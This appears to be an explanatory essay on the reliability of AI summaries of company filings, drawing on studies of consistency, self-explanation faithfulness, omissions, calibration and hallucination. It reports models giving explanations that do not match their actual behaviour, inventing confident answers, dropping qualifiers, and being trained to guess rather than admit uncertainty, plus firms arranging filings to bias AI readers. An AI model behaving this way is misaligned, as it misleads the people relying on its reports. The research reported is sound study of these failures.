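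Consistent answers tend to be right more often than inconsistent ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found this for all four models it tested over 8,000 runs, although the pattern reversed for three of them on the hardest tasks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found a positive link, but a weak one. On about three-quarters of a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Filings are easier than those questions and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, so this is no reason to expect a 48% error rate in a summary, but it shows that a model can consistently repeat a wrong answer.

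*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) shows the same thing in a test of newer models on legal documents. Astra gave the same label every time on 28 of 30 items, and six of those labels were wrong. Sonnet did so on 25 items, and one of those labels was wrong. A user who chose the more consistent model would have picked Astra, which had more persistent errors.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) explains mathematically when agreement among a model's runs can be trusted. If the wrong answers split evenly between two alternatives, neither can appear in more than half of the runs, so an answer that does must be right. If all the wrong answers are the same, that answer can appear in any share of the runs, and even near-total agreement doesn't prove an answer right. Unstated definitions usually lead to the second case, because most answers rely on the same customary reading.

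Asking a different company's model is of limited help because both models have probably learned the same customary reading. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), a study of models that evaluate other models' output, found that 60% of errors were highly consistent and that combining several models did not detect them.

### Asking for definitions and calculations

A better approach is to settle the definitions before the model writes the summary. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models answered 93% to 95% of their questions correctly when the prompt specified the intended reading and included a passage with both figures. When the models had to discover the intended reading by asking a simulated user, the best score on the full test was 28.9%, by a smaller open model, and GPT-5 scored 20.2%. The scores are low partly because the researchers discarded questions that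 a model could readily answer as intended without help. But the gap suggests that the user, who knows what the summary is for, should choose the definitions.

Models seldom offer that choice unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely raise the ambiguity when answering. They were even less likely to ask for clarification when given retrieved text. A summary request always comes with a document, so it belongs with the cases where models were less likely to ask.

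Simply telling a model to ask more questions doesn't work well. When Wang and colleagues required four questions before each answer, GPT-5's score dropped from 20.2% to 1.5%. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested general-knowledge questions and found that frequent clarification cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but more than doubled the length of conversations and slightly reduced accuracy. In a pilot of 50 financial questions, GPT-5's score rose from 34% to 46% when it had to list the open choices first (company or segment, period, measure and so on), ask about those, and answer only once they were settled.

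For a filing, the equivalent is to ask, before requesting the summary, for a list of the other definitions or versions of each headline figure in the filing, with the number for each. With Harrow, the list should put total revenue next to contract revenue. The user can then choose between them and ask for a summary that names the definition in each statement. For example, "Total revenue grew 7.8%, all of it from leasing" removes the problem with six more words than the original.

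The list may be incomplete, and a precise request can't make unclear data clear. Yadav and colleagues rewrote their questions to name the exact field needed, but wrong answers fell only from 131 to 130 out of 558. The definition may also be outside the file. Loan agreements are normally exhibits, so a user who uploads only the main report can't expect the model to identify which add-backs Harrow's lenders allow.

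The reader can then ask for the calculation. If the model shows leverage as 600 ÷ 186 = 3.23, anyone with the loan agreement can see that $186m is the wrong EBITDA for this purpose. For a growth rate, the reader should ask for both years' figures and the exact row labels. The labels need checking too. When Turner asked the Perplexity tool for a breakdown of Microsoft's current assets in March 2025, it returned figures from June 2024 but attributed them to the March report. It corrected them only after he said they were wrong.

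### Whether the model's explanation is the real one

A serious objection to this questioning is that when a user asks why the summary says "comfortably", the model writes new text that may not describe what produced the original word. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable and faithful if it reflects what actually led to the output. This sense of "faithful" differs from a summary being faithful to its source. Faithful explanations are hard to tell from merely plausible ones because nobody can directly observe the process they are supposed to describe.

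*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features planted in a prompt could bias a model's stated reasoning, and that Madsen and colleagues found low faithfulness across several models in 2024. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) confirmed that models' self-explanations are often unfaithful, but found that extra training could make them more faithful on simple classification tasks.

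The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has provided a third of the possible improvement.

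Across 18 models and 7,000 such pairs, explanations gave between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Models' own explanations also worked better than those written for them by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes.

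Better models may not solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their answers, then tried the edits. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models they tested. Their test measures something different, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions about faithfulness can change with the method. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing methods don't suit self-explanations, partly because both answers and explanations can vary between identical runs.

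The tests by Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions and yes-or-no decisions, so their percentages can't be applied to a 200-page filing. In a case from Yadav and colleagues that is closer to Harrow's, GPT-4.1 had to work out what an investor living abroad would receive from selling a fund. When asked directly, it correctly stated that the payer withholds 30% tax on the gain, yet in all ten runs it gave the amount before tax. Similarly, a model that correctly states the loan agreement's definition of EBITDA when asked may still have used management's figure in the summary.

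The objection is much weaker against a calculation than against a reason. Whether or not the model divided 600 by 186, the reader can check that 3.23 follows from those numbers and that the loan agreement requires 166 instead of 186. A reason such as "I wrote 'comfortably' because the ratio is well below the cap" cannot be checked this way. The reader can, however, try a small version of Mayne and colleagues' test by giving the model the same request in a new conversation, with EBITDA of $166m. If the model still writes "comfortably" when the ratio is 3.61, the size of the gap between the ratio and the cap probably had little to do with the choice of word.

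## What the summary leaves out or gives too little weight

The sentence "Total revenue grew 7.8%, all of it from leasing" is correct and specifies which measure of revenue it uses, but it can still mislead. Suppose a note near the back of Harrow's filing discloses that one customer pays $70m of the $110m leasing income, under a contract that ends in nine months. If that customer leaves and nothing else changes, Harrow loses 5.6% of its annual revenue. A summary that omits the note contains no false statement, but it makes the leasing growth look like good news.

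Omissions like this are harder to notice than errors. A reader can find errors by checking the summary's statements against the filing, but checking all twenty would not lead to the note about the leasing customer. To find that omission, the reader would have to read the 200 pages that the summary was supposed to replace.

A one-page summary has to drop nearly everything, so a gap is not suspicious in itself. If the summary doesn't mention dependence on a large customer, Harrow may have no such customer, or the model may have treated the dependence as minor. An intermediate summary may also have omitted the note about it, or a search may never have retrieved the page. The finished summary looks the same in each case. Many readers will assume there is no such customer, because a competent human analyst who had found one would probably have mentioned it.

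### How often a summary changes the verdict

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a summary leads to a different investment view from the full text. The study used 300 management's discussion sections from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4 mini reduced each text to bullet points about 4% as long. That is long by Harrow's standard, since 4% of 200 pages is eight pages.

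Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether the stock's outlook was negative, neutral or positive, both from the full text and from the summary. Models sometimes change their verdict when they read the same text twice, so the first row of the table shows how often that happened.

| What the judging models read | Verdict changed, management's discussion | Verdict changed, earnings calls |
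|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary made in pieces | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| A summary whose prompt asked for qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| One of two such summaries, chosen after a check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The ordinary summary changed the verdict on roughly one in four management's discussions, after allowing for the changes that rereading alone would produce. Longer summaries did not solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues varied the length from 5 to 40 bullet points on a smaller set of documents, verdicts still changed much more often than they did on rereading.

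To find out what the summaries had left out, they split the documents into single facts and sorted these into three groups. Headline facts are the main news, such as Harrow's 7.8% growth. Context facts are the caveats, comparisons and offsetting items that help a reader interpret the news, such as the end date of the leasing contract. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the management's discussions but only 9% of those in the summaries.

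Lee and colleagues then added the missing context back to the summaries that had changed a verdict. This restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Missing context therefore explains some of the changed verdicts, but probably not most. The summaries of earnings calls kept most of the context and still changed the verdict on a quarter of the calls, so which headline facts a summary selects and emphasizes may matter as much.

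The easiest remedy in the table is a prompt that users can copy. It asked the model to keep, with each point, any comparison, caveat or offsetting signal a reader needs to interpret it. This cut the rate for management's discussions by a third, with summaries of about the same length. The improvement for earnings calls was small and could be due to chance.

All of these verdicts came from small, cheap models, and the study did not test whether human investors would change their minds as often. An analyst who already knows Harrow's customers might not need the note.

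### Whether omissions lean one way

A consistent lean in what summaries omit doesn't cancel out across many documents. If omissions were random, an investor who read summaries of fifty companies would find some too rosy and some too gloomy, and the average would be about right. Lee and colleagues compared four summarising models and found that some tended to push verdicts up and others down. Any two of them led to the same verdict on only about 75% of documents. Someone who always uses the same product may therefore get the same tilt in every summary, with nothing to compare it against.

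William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal also treat the problem as systematic in "LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error", which they revised in July 2026. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they study errors of omission, where the model drops something that is in the text, and errors of injection, where it adds something that isn't. They had four models summarise the risk factors and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024 and examined how the two kinds of error affect the results.

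The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, and newer models have overtaken all of them. Their error rates are more useful for judging older research that relied on these models than for judging a summary made today.

### A risk the model can report but does not use

Lee and colleagues use the verdict from the full text as their benchmark, but a model given the full text may still give an important passage almost no weight. Liu and Liu tested for this in *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft from August 2026.

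They started with the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote a risk disclosure for each one, such as a covenant with little room left or a lawsuit settlement, always with specific amounts. The new paragraph had to fit the rest of the filing without changes anywhere else. For each company they also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length. The model read a short version of the filing that contained either the risk or one of the neutral paragraphs, and then chose between buy, hold and sell. Liu and Liu could read the probability it gave to each choice directly from the software. They defined the effect of the disclosure as:

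sell probability with the risk − average sell probability with the five neutral paragraphs

They then lengthened the document from 2,000 tokens to 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company or the risk. A complete filing would have included other news about the company, which might reasonably lead a reader to give any one risk less weight. Unrelated text gives the reader no such reason, so the effect should have stayed the same.

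With the main model, the risk disclosure raised the sell probability by 3.2 percentage points in the shortest document. The effect was 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. Any extra paragraph shifts a model's output a little, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure that shift. At 32,000 tokens and beyond, the risk disclosure had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph.

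In separate runs, they asked the model directly what the filing said about the risk. It gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length, and it never claimed to find the risk in a neutral version. So the model could report the covenant and its limit, but its recommendation was the same as it would have been without them.

Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. In the short document, the model's sell probability was 23 points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. When the document was 128,000 tokens long, the gap was 4 points, but the model still ranked pairs of versions correctly 79% of the time, down from 93%. A summary could therefore put a company's risks in a sensible order and still end with an overall assessment that hardly reflects them.

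### Other models and real disclosures

The main model is a small base model, meaning it has not had the further training that makes a chatbot. Nobody would choose it to analyse filings, but Liu and Liu used it because they could examine its internals. The table gives their results for that model and four others, in percentage points. The figures for qwen3.8-max, a commercial model from Alibaba, refer to the stated probability of default within twelve months, so they are not comparable with the rest.

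| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base (main model) | +3.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| gemma-4-12B | +4.7 | +1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +10.5 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +3.4 |
| qwen3.8-max (default probability) | +6.1 | +3.8 | +4.6 | +3.2 |

At full length, the larger Qwen3.5-27B lost about two-thirds of the effect but still responded to the risk about as much as the main model did in the shortest document. The response of qwen3.8-max roughly halved, but with twelve companies that fall could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model, did worse. The effect on its recommendation fell from 16.5 points to 2.9, and at the two longest lengths it could report the risk for only seven of the twelve companies.

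Better models therefore seem to keep using a disclosure in longer documents. Liu and Liu did not test the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may do better still. The University of Melbourne's *Supporting a more robust use of AI in finance* describes two tests of financial analysis in which Antoine Didisheim and Attila Balogh found that, beyond a certain point, more context made a model's answers less accurate.

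Because Liu and Liu had written the risks themselves, they also tested real disclosures. They found 20 10-Ks from 2026, each with a self-contained disclosure that gave specific amounts, and compared the model's judgement with and without that passage. They also deleted any other passage that repeated the amounts. In an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised Qwen3.5-27B's sell probability by 3.7 points on average, though the margin of error just included zero. For the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news, the increase was 4.2 points and the margin excluded zero. In the complete filings, the average effect was 0.0 points, even though the model reported the disclosure correctly in all 20.

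This evidence is weaker than that from the main experiment. Liu and Liu call the analysis exploratory, and the smaller main model didn't respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpt. The complete filing also contains other information about the company, so it may be reasonable to give the disclosures less weight there. Still, an average effect of zero is hard to defend as a careful weighing of 16 pieces of bad news.

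Their examination of the main model suggests why this happens. Where the model read the passage, its internal record of the risk was as clear in the long document as in the short one. Two routes carry that information to the judgement. The model can look back at the original words, and it also keeps a running summary of fixed size, in which each fact shares the space with more text as the document grows. In the short document, Liu and Liu replaced the running summary with one from a neutral version, and about two-thirds of the disclosure's effect disappeared, even though the model could still look back at the words. Blocking the look-back route removed a little under half of the effect. The two shares overlap, so they needn't add up to 100%. Many models have no running summary, and how they carry the information to the judgement is unknown.

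### Summarising in pieces and asking first

Liu and Liu then changed the steps the model took before giving its judgement. The effects are again in percentage points of sell probability for the main model.

| What happened before the judgement | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model read the document | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| It made notes on each piece and used only the notes | −0.1 | −0.1 |
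| It saw the risk paragraph again, word for word | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| It first answered a question about the risk | +12.6 | +8.5 |

Working from notes removed the effect even at 2,000 tokens, when the whole document fitted into one piece. This was because the risk was missing from all 24 sets of saved notes on the short documents and from 21 of the 24 on the longest. The model had copied facts from the start of each piece, such as revenue, expenses and cash, until it reached the length limit, often in mid-sentence. A more generous limit or better instructions might have kept the risk in the notes, so the result doesn't prove that every tool that works in pieces has this problem.

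Only the arrangement in the last row worked well. The model first answered a question about the particular risk, including the amounts, and then made its judgement with both that answer and the full document in its input. At 128,000 tokens the effect was 8.5 points, and the recommendation moved in the expected direction for all twelve companies. The effect was 5.5 points when the unrelated text came after the filing instead of before it. A short, structured statement that Liu and Liu wrote themselves worked about as well as the model's own answer. Using more computation, through the extended reasoning settings of qwen3.8-max, did not restore the effect in the long document.

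A user can copy this by first asking what the filing says about debt terms, large customers or lawsuits, including amounts, and then asking for the summary in the same conversation. But the user has to know which risks to ask about, and someone who has never heard of Harrow's leasing customer may not think to ask about it. The question may also make the model exaggerate the risk. The 8.5-point effect is more than twice the effect the same risk had in a short document with no question, and no correct figure exists to show which is closer to the right weight.

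### When a correct quotation reassures the reader

A careful reader of the Harrow summary might doubt the word "comfortably" and ask the chatbot about the covenant in the filing. The chatbot quotes the cap of 3.75 times EBITDA word for word and cites the right page. Most people would take this as a sign that the summary accounted for the covenant.

Liu and Liu's results give little support for that conclusion. In their experiments, models quoted a risk correctly and made the same recommendation they would have made without it. The reader's question names the covenant and so directs the model to the passage, but nothing directed it there when it wrote the summary. The quotation proves that the passage is in the file and that the model can find it when asked, but it is weak evidence that the passage influenced the word "comfortably".

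Liu and Liu recommend testing whether the judgement changes when the information does. A reader can do a rough version of this by deleting the covenant passage from a copy of the filing and summarising it again. If "comfortably" still appears, the covenant can't have been the reason for the word. If the word disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because summaries also vary between identical requests.

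### Qualifiers that disappear

An omission can be as small as a few words. Grawitch's *AI Overgeneralizes Science* discusses a 2025 study in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific work. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original text. For example, a model might change "23% of participants reported" an effect to "people report" it. It might also move a past result into the present tense, changing "participants reported lower anxiety" to "the intervention reduces anxiety", or turn a cautious finding into advice.

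Many widely used models overgeneralised in their summaries even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models appeared more prone to it. The AI summaries were also substantially more likely to contain broad generalisations than experts' summaries of medical articles for doctors.

All of these changes have equivalents in summaries of company filings. A 10-K typically states that the company was in compliance with its covenants on a particular date. "Harrow complies with its covenants" drops the date, so a reader the following autumn may take it as current. "Management expects leasing to grow if its largest customer renews" can become "leasing is set to grow", which drops the condition and the attribution to management.

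Grawitch objects that, for much of the study, summaries were judged against the wording of a paper's abstract, which is among the most cautious and compressed parts of a scientific paper. Researchers generalise much further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. He argues that a summary can therefore fail for stating what many readers would reasonably infer from the paper, because the abstract doesn't spell it out. In his view, the study shows that models change the original wording, but not which of those changes are unreasonable.

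That objection is fair for science, where a broader claim may well be true, but it is weaker for filings. The date in a covenant statement is part of what the company asserts, and no body of outside knowledge makes it safe to assume that Harrow still complies nine months later. The objection also doesn't explain why the experts' summaries generalised less, although Grawitch suggests that doctors' summaries may be unusually cautious.

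Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this check anecdotal, and one article is far too little evidence that newer models no longer have the problem. But it suggests that the rates from 2025 may not hold for current models.

### Filings arranged to suit AI readers

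A summary may lack important information because the company chose not to publish it. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* uses the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to study how companies respond to AI readers, and finds that firms whose disclosures get more AI processing cut back on what they publish voluntarily. One proposed reason is that AI hallucinations make it harder for users to tell whether a company has withheld something.

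According to Bloomberg Government, some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives don't want to highlight. The article names no such company and gives no measure of how well this works.

The evidence on how to hide something from a model is mixed. Liu and Liu cite earlier research in which models answered questions less accurately when the relevant material was in the middle of a long text. In their own tests, however, moving the risk further from the final question made almost no difference to the main model, while adding text did. Text about similar risks may be especially distracting. When Liu and Liu surrounded the disclosure with other companies' risk disclosures, it raised qwen3.8-max's stated probability of default by 3.7 points in the shortest document, down from 5.5. At 8,000 tokens, the disclosure lowered that probability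 by 4.3 points.

A company could get a similar result by adding more routine risk factors. Many are lengthening that section, for whatever reason. Bloomberg Government cites a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California that found more than 45% of the S&P 500 companies studied had added pages to it in the past year.

Bradford Levy, who researches AI and financial markets at the University of Chicago, thinks AI makes the SEC's campaign against long filings increasingly irrelevant, because software can read any amount of text. Liu and Liu's results count against that view, since the effect of a single disclosure shrank as the document grew. Levy also argues that the regulator should pay more attention to how managers try to bias what AI readers take from a filing. In a lab exercise, his students try to get a more favourable response from a model by reordering the disclosure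 without rewriting any of it, for instance by moving section seven to the front of the 10-K. This works because some models are less likely to look at material in the middle of a document.

Other students in the class then try to undo the bias. An investor can try the same with Harrow's filing by moving the notes to the front of a copy, asking for a summary of that copy, and looking for anything that appears in only one of the two summaries.

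## Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

A reader who can't check all twenty statements in the Harrow summary might ask the model for its confidence in each one, then check only those with low confidence. This saves time only if the model gives lower confidence to wrong statements. Its percentages may instead be too high throughout, or they may be right on average but nearly as high for wrong statements as for right ones.

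### Calibration measured on twenty statements

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose the model gives 90% confidence to 12 of the Harrow statements and 60% to the other 8, and the reader then checks all 20 against the filing.

| Stated confidence | Statements | Right | Share right | Gap |
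|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the statements:

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.10

The model's stated confidence therefore differs from its accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that gap comes from the statements it gave 90% confidence. When a model gives many different percentages, researchers first group them into bands, and their choice of bands somewhat affects the result.

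The Brier score squares the difference between each statement's confidence and its outcome (1 if the statement is right, 0 if it is wrong), then averages the squares. For a statement at 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 60%, it is 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong.

(9 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) ÷ 20 = 0.22

Zero is a perfect score. More than half of the total here comes from the three statements that were given 90% confidence but were wrong, because squaring gives confident errors more weight.

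Twenty statements are too few to judge a model's calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence in each of twelve statements would still get nine or fewer right about one time in nine. A reader can't measure calibration from one summary and has to rely on larger tests.

### Why a calibrated model may not locate the errors

In the example, 14 of the 20 statements (70%) are right. If the model had given every statement 70% confidence, its expected calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.21, slightly better than before. But the confidence scores would not help the reader tell which six statements were wrong.

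A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right statement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right statement has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that assigns 70% every time scores 0.5. The one that assigns 90% or 60% scores 0.57, so its percentages are only slightly more useful for deciding what to check.

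### Internal probabilities, stated confidence and tone

A model's "confidence" can mean the probabilities it computes as it writes, a percentage it gives when asked, or how sure its prose sounds. These may not match, and most readers of a summary see only the prose.

A model's internal probabilities measure how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next, which is only indirectly related to whether the sentence is true. If a model could equally well write "rose" or "grew", it splits the probability between them, even though both words describe the same change in Harrow's revenue. If it has taken a figure from the wrong column, it may still give "$71m" a probability near 100%. Software developers can sometimes see these probabilities, but chatbots don't normally display them.

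The later stages of training can make these probabilities less reliable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) noted that training after the initial stage reduces hallucination but also calibration. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar loss of calibration in four families of small open models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' overconfidence (their probabilities minus their accuracy) grew by 9 percentage points from the stage where they learn from example answers to the stage where they learn which answers people or other models prefer.

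The percentage a model gives when asked how confident it is may, like its explanations, have little to do with how it wrote the original statement. Moon tested how far stated confidence matches behaviour on short factual questions. The models stated their confidence in their answers, and were separately given the same questions and told to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold. They should have answered when their stated confidence was above the threshold and abstained when it was below, but they answered the questions above it only 6 percentage points more often than those below it.

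Moon then gave the models a candidate answer, its chance of being correct and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it), the models scored 0.04. They had 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the models anyone would choose to summarise a 10-K. Larger models respond more to thresholds, but Moon cites research by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer anything it had at least a 10% chance of getting right.

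The tone of a model's answer can mislead even when the answer includes qualifications. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and all three invented an expansion. ChatGPT's answer began by noting that the letters could have different meanings in different contexts, then gave a made-up phrase as one of the most common. The qualification sounds careful, but it gave no sign that the phrase itself might be wrong.

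In a summary of a filing, cautious words may also come from the company. Risk factors are full of "may" and "could", so "Harrow may lose customers" can simply repeat the filing's wording rather than reflect the model's confidence.

### Signals of error in longer financial answers

Most calibration research uses short questions with one correct answer. A long answer can be partly right, and a single confidence percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. The document-based benchmark from Cheng and colleagues tests long answers but records only whether they pass, so it can't show whether the models stated lower confidence in the answers that failed.

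*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on financial text. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, normally sampled ten answers to each question and tested thirteen ways of using them to estimate whether the model was wrong. Some methods measured how far the answers differed in meaning, some used token probabilities, and others combined the two. The table gives AUROC for four methods with GPT-5.4.

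| Method | Short finance and law questions | Short questions about a passage | Financial summaries | Multi-part questions on filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, with answers sorted into groups by meaning | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement, measured by degree | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Token probabilities combined with disagreement | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

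Token probabilities helped flag errors on the short questions but did little better than chance on the financial summaries, and grouping sampled answers did no better there. In 99% of wrong financial summaries, all the model's sampled answers fell into one group because it kept repeating the same mistake. Measuring small differences in meaning worked better for GPT-5.4 but failed for the older GPT-4.1-mini, where it scored 0.47.

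These rankings are uncertain. The financial summaries came from 171 invented texts with easily confused names, and there were only 30 multi-part questions. On every dataset, the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method. GPT-5.4 also returned the probability of only one candidate for each token instead of the five requested, which may have weakened the token-based methods.

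A score of 0.75 would help a bank decide which of a thousand summaries to review first. It is much less useful to someone with one summary of Harrow, because it applies to the whole answer and doesn't show which statement is wrong.

### Why training may reward confident guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Their argument covers how models first learn from text and how developers test them afterwards.

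A model first learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which teaches it regular patterns such as spelling. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can only produce a plausible date, even if the training text contains no errors. In the 2026 version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

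Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They typically give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Developers use test scores to choose training methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

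The problem appeared in a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model first answered normally, then with a check in which it answered twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
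| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but lowered its accuracy by seven percentage points. Most people who rely on the answers would accept that trade, but a developer who ranks versions by accuracy would not.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test penalises errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, a model with probability p of being right can expect

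p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every one scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

### How far the incentive explanation holds

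Evidence from training supports the explanation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse when developers train models on the tests. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rewards only responses with a number that matches the answer key, so a model trained on it learns to produce a number even when it should decline.

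Stating the penalty in a prompt is a less certain remedy. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the small models' average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the mention of abstaining had affected the models far more than the number had. When required to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so abstaining on 91% meant losing many correct answers.

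*I-CALM* (2026) also states payoffs in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. According to Moon, its results fit the view that offering a reward for abstaining matters more than the size of the reward. So a user who adds "say so if you are not sure" may well make a model decline more often, but not necessarily on the right questions.

The 2023 result that calibrated models must hallucinate applies to models that have not yet been trained to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a finished model can abstain when uncertain.

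The account fits summaries less well than it fits questions answered from memory. Harrow's net income is printed in the filing, so a model that reports last year's $71m has misread the document, and the error has little to do with how rare the fact was in its training data. The account is more relevant when a search fails to retrieve the debt note. The model can then either say that the information is missing or write something plausible about the covenant, like a student who doesn't know the answer.

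### Knowledge and admitted ignorance on AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience*, the first version of which had 6,000 questions in six areas, including business, law and health. The benchmark's main score rewards right answers, deducts for wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

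The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. This means that it did not answer 43% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50%, so when they did not have a right answer, both declined to answer more often than GPT-5.5 did.

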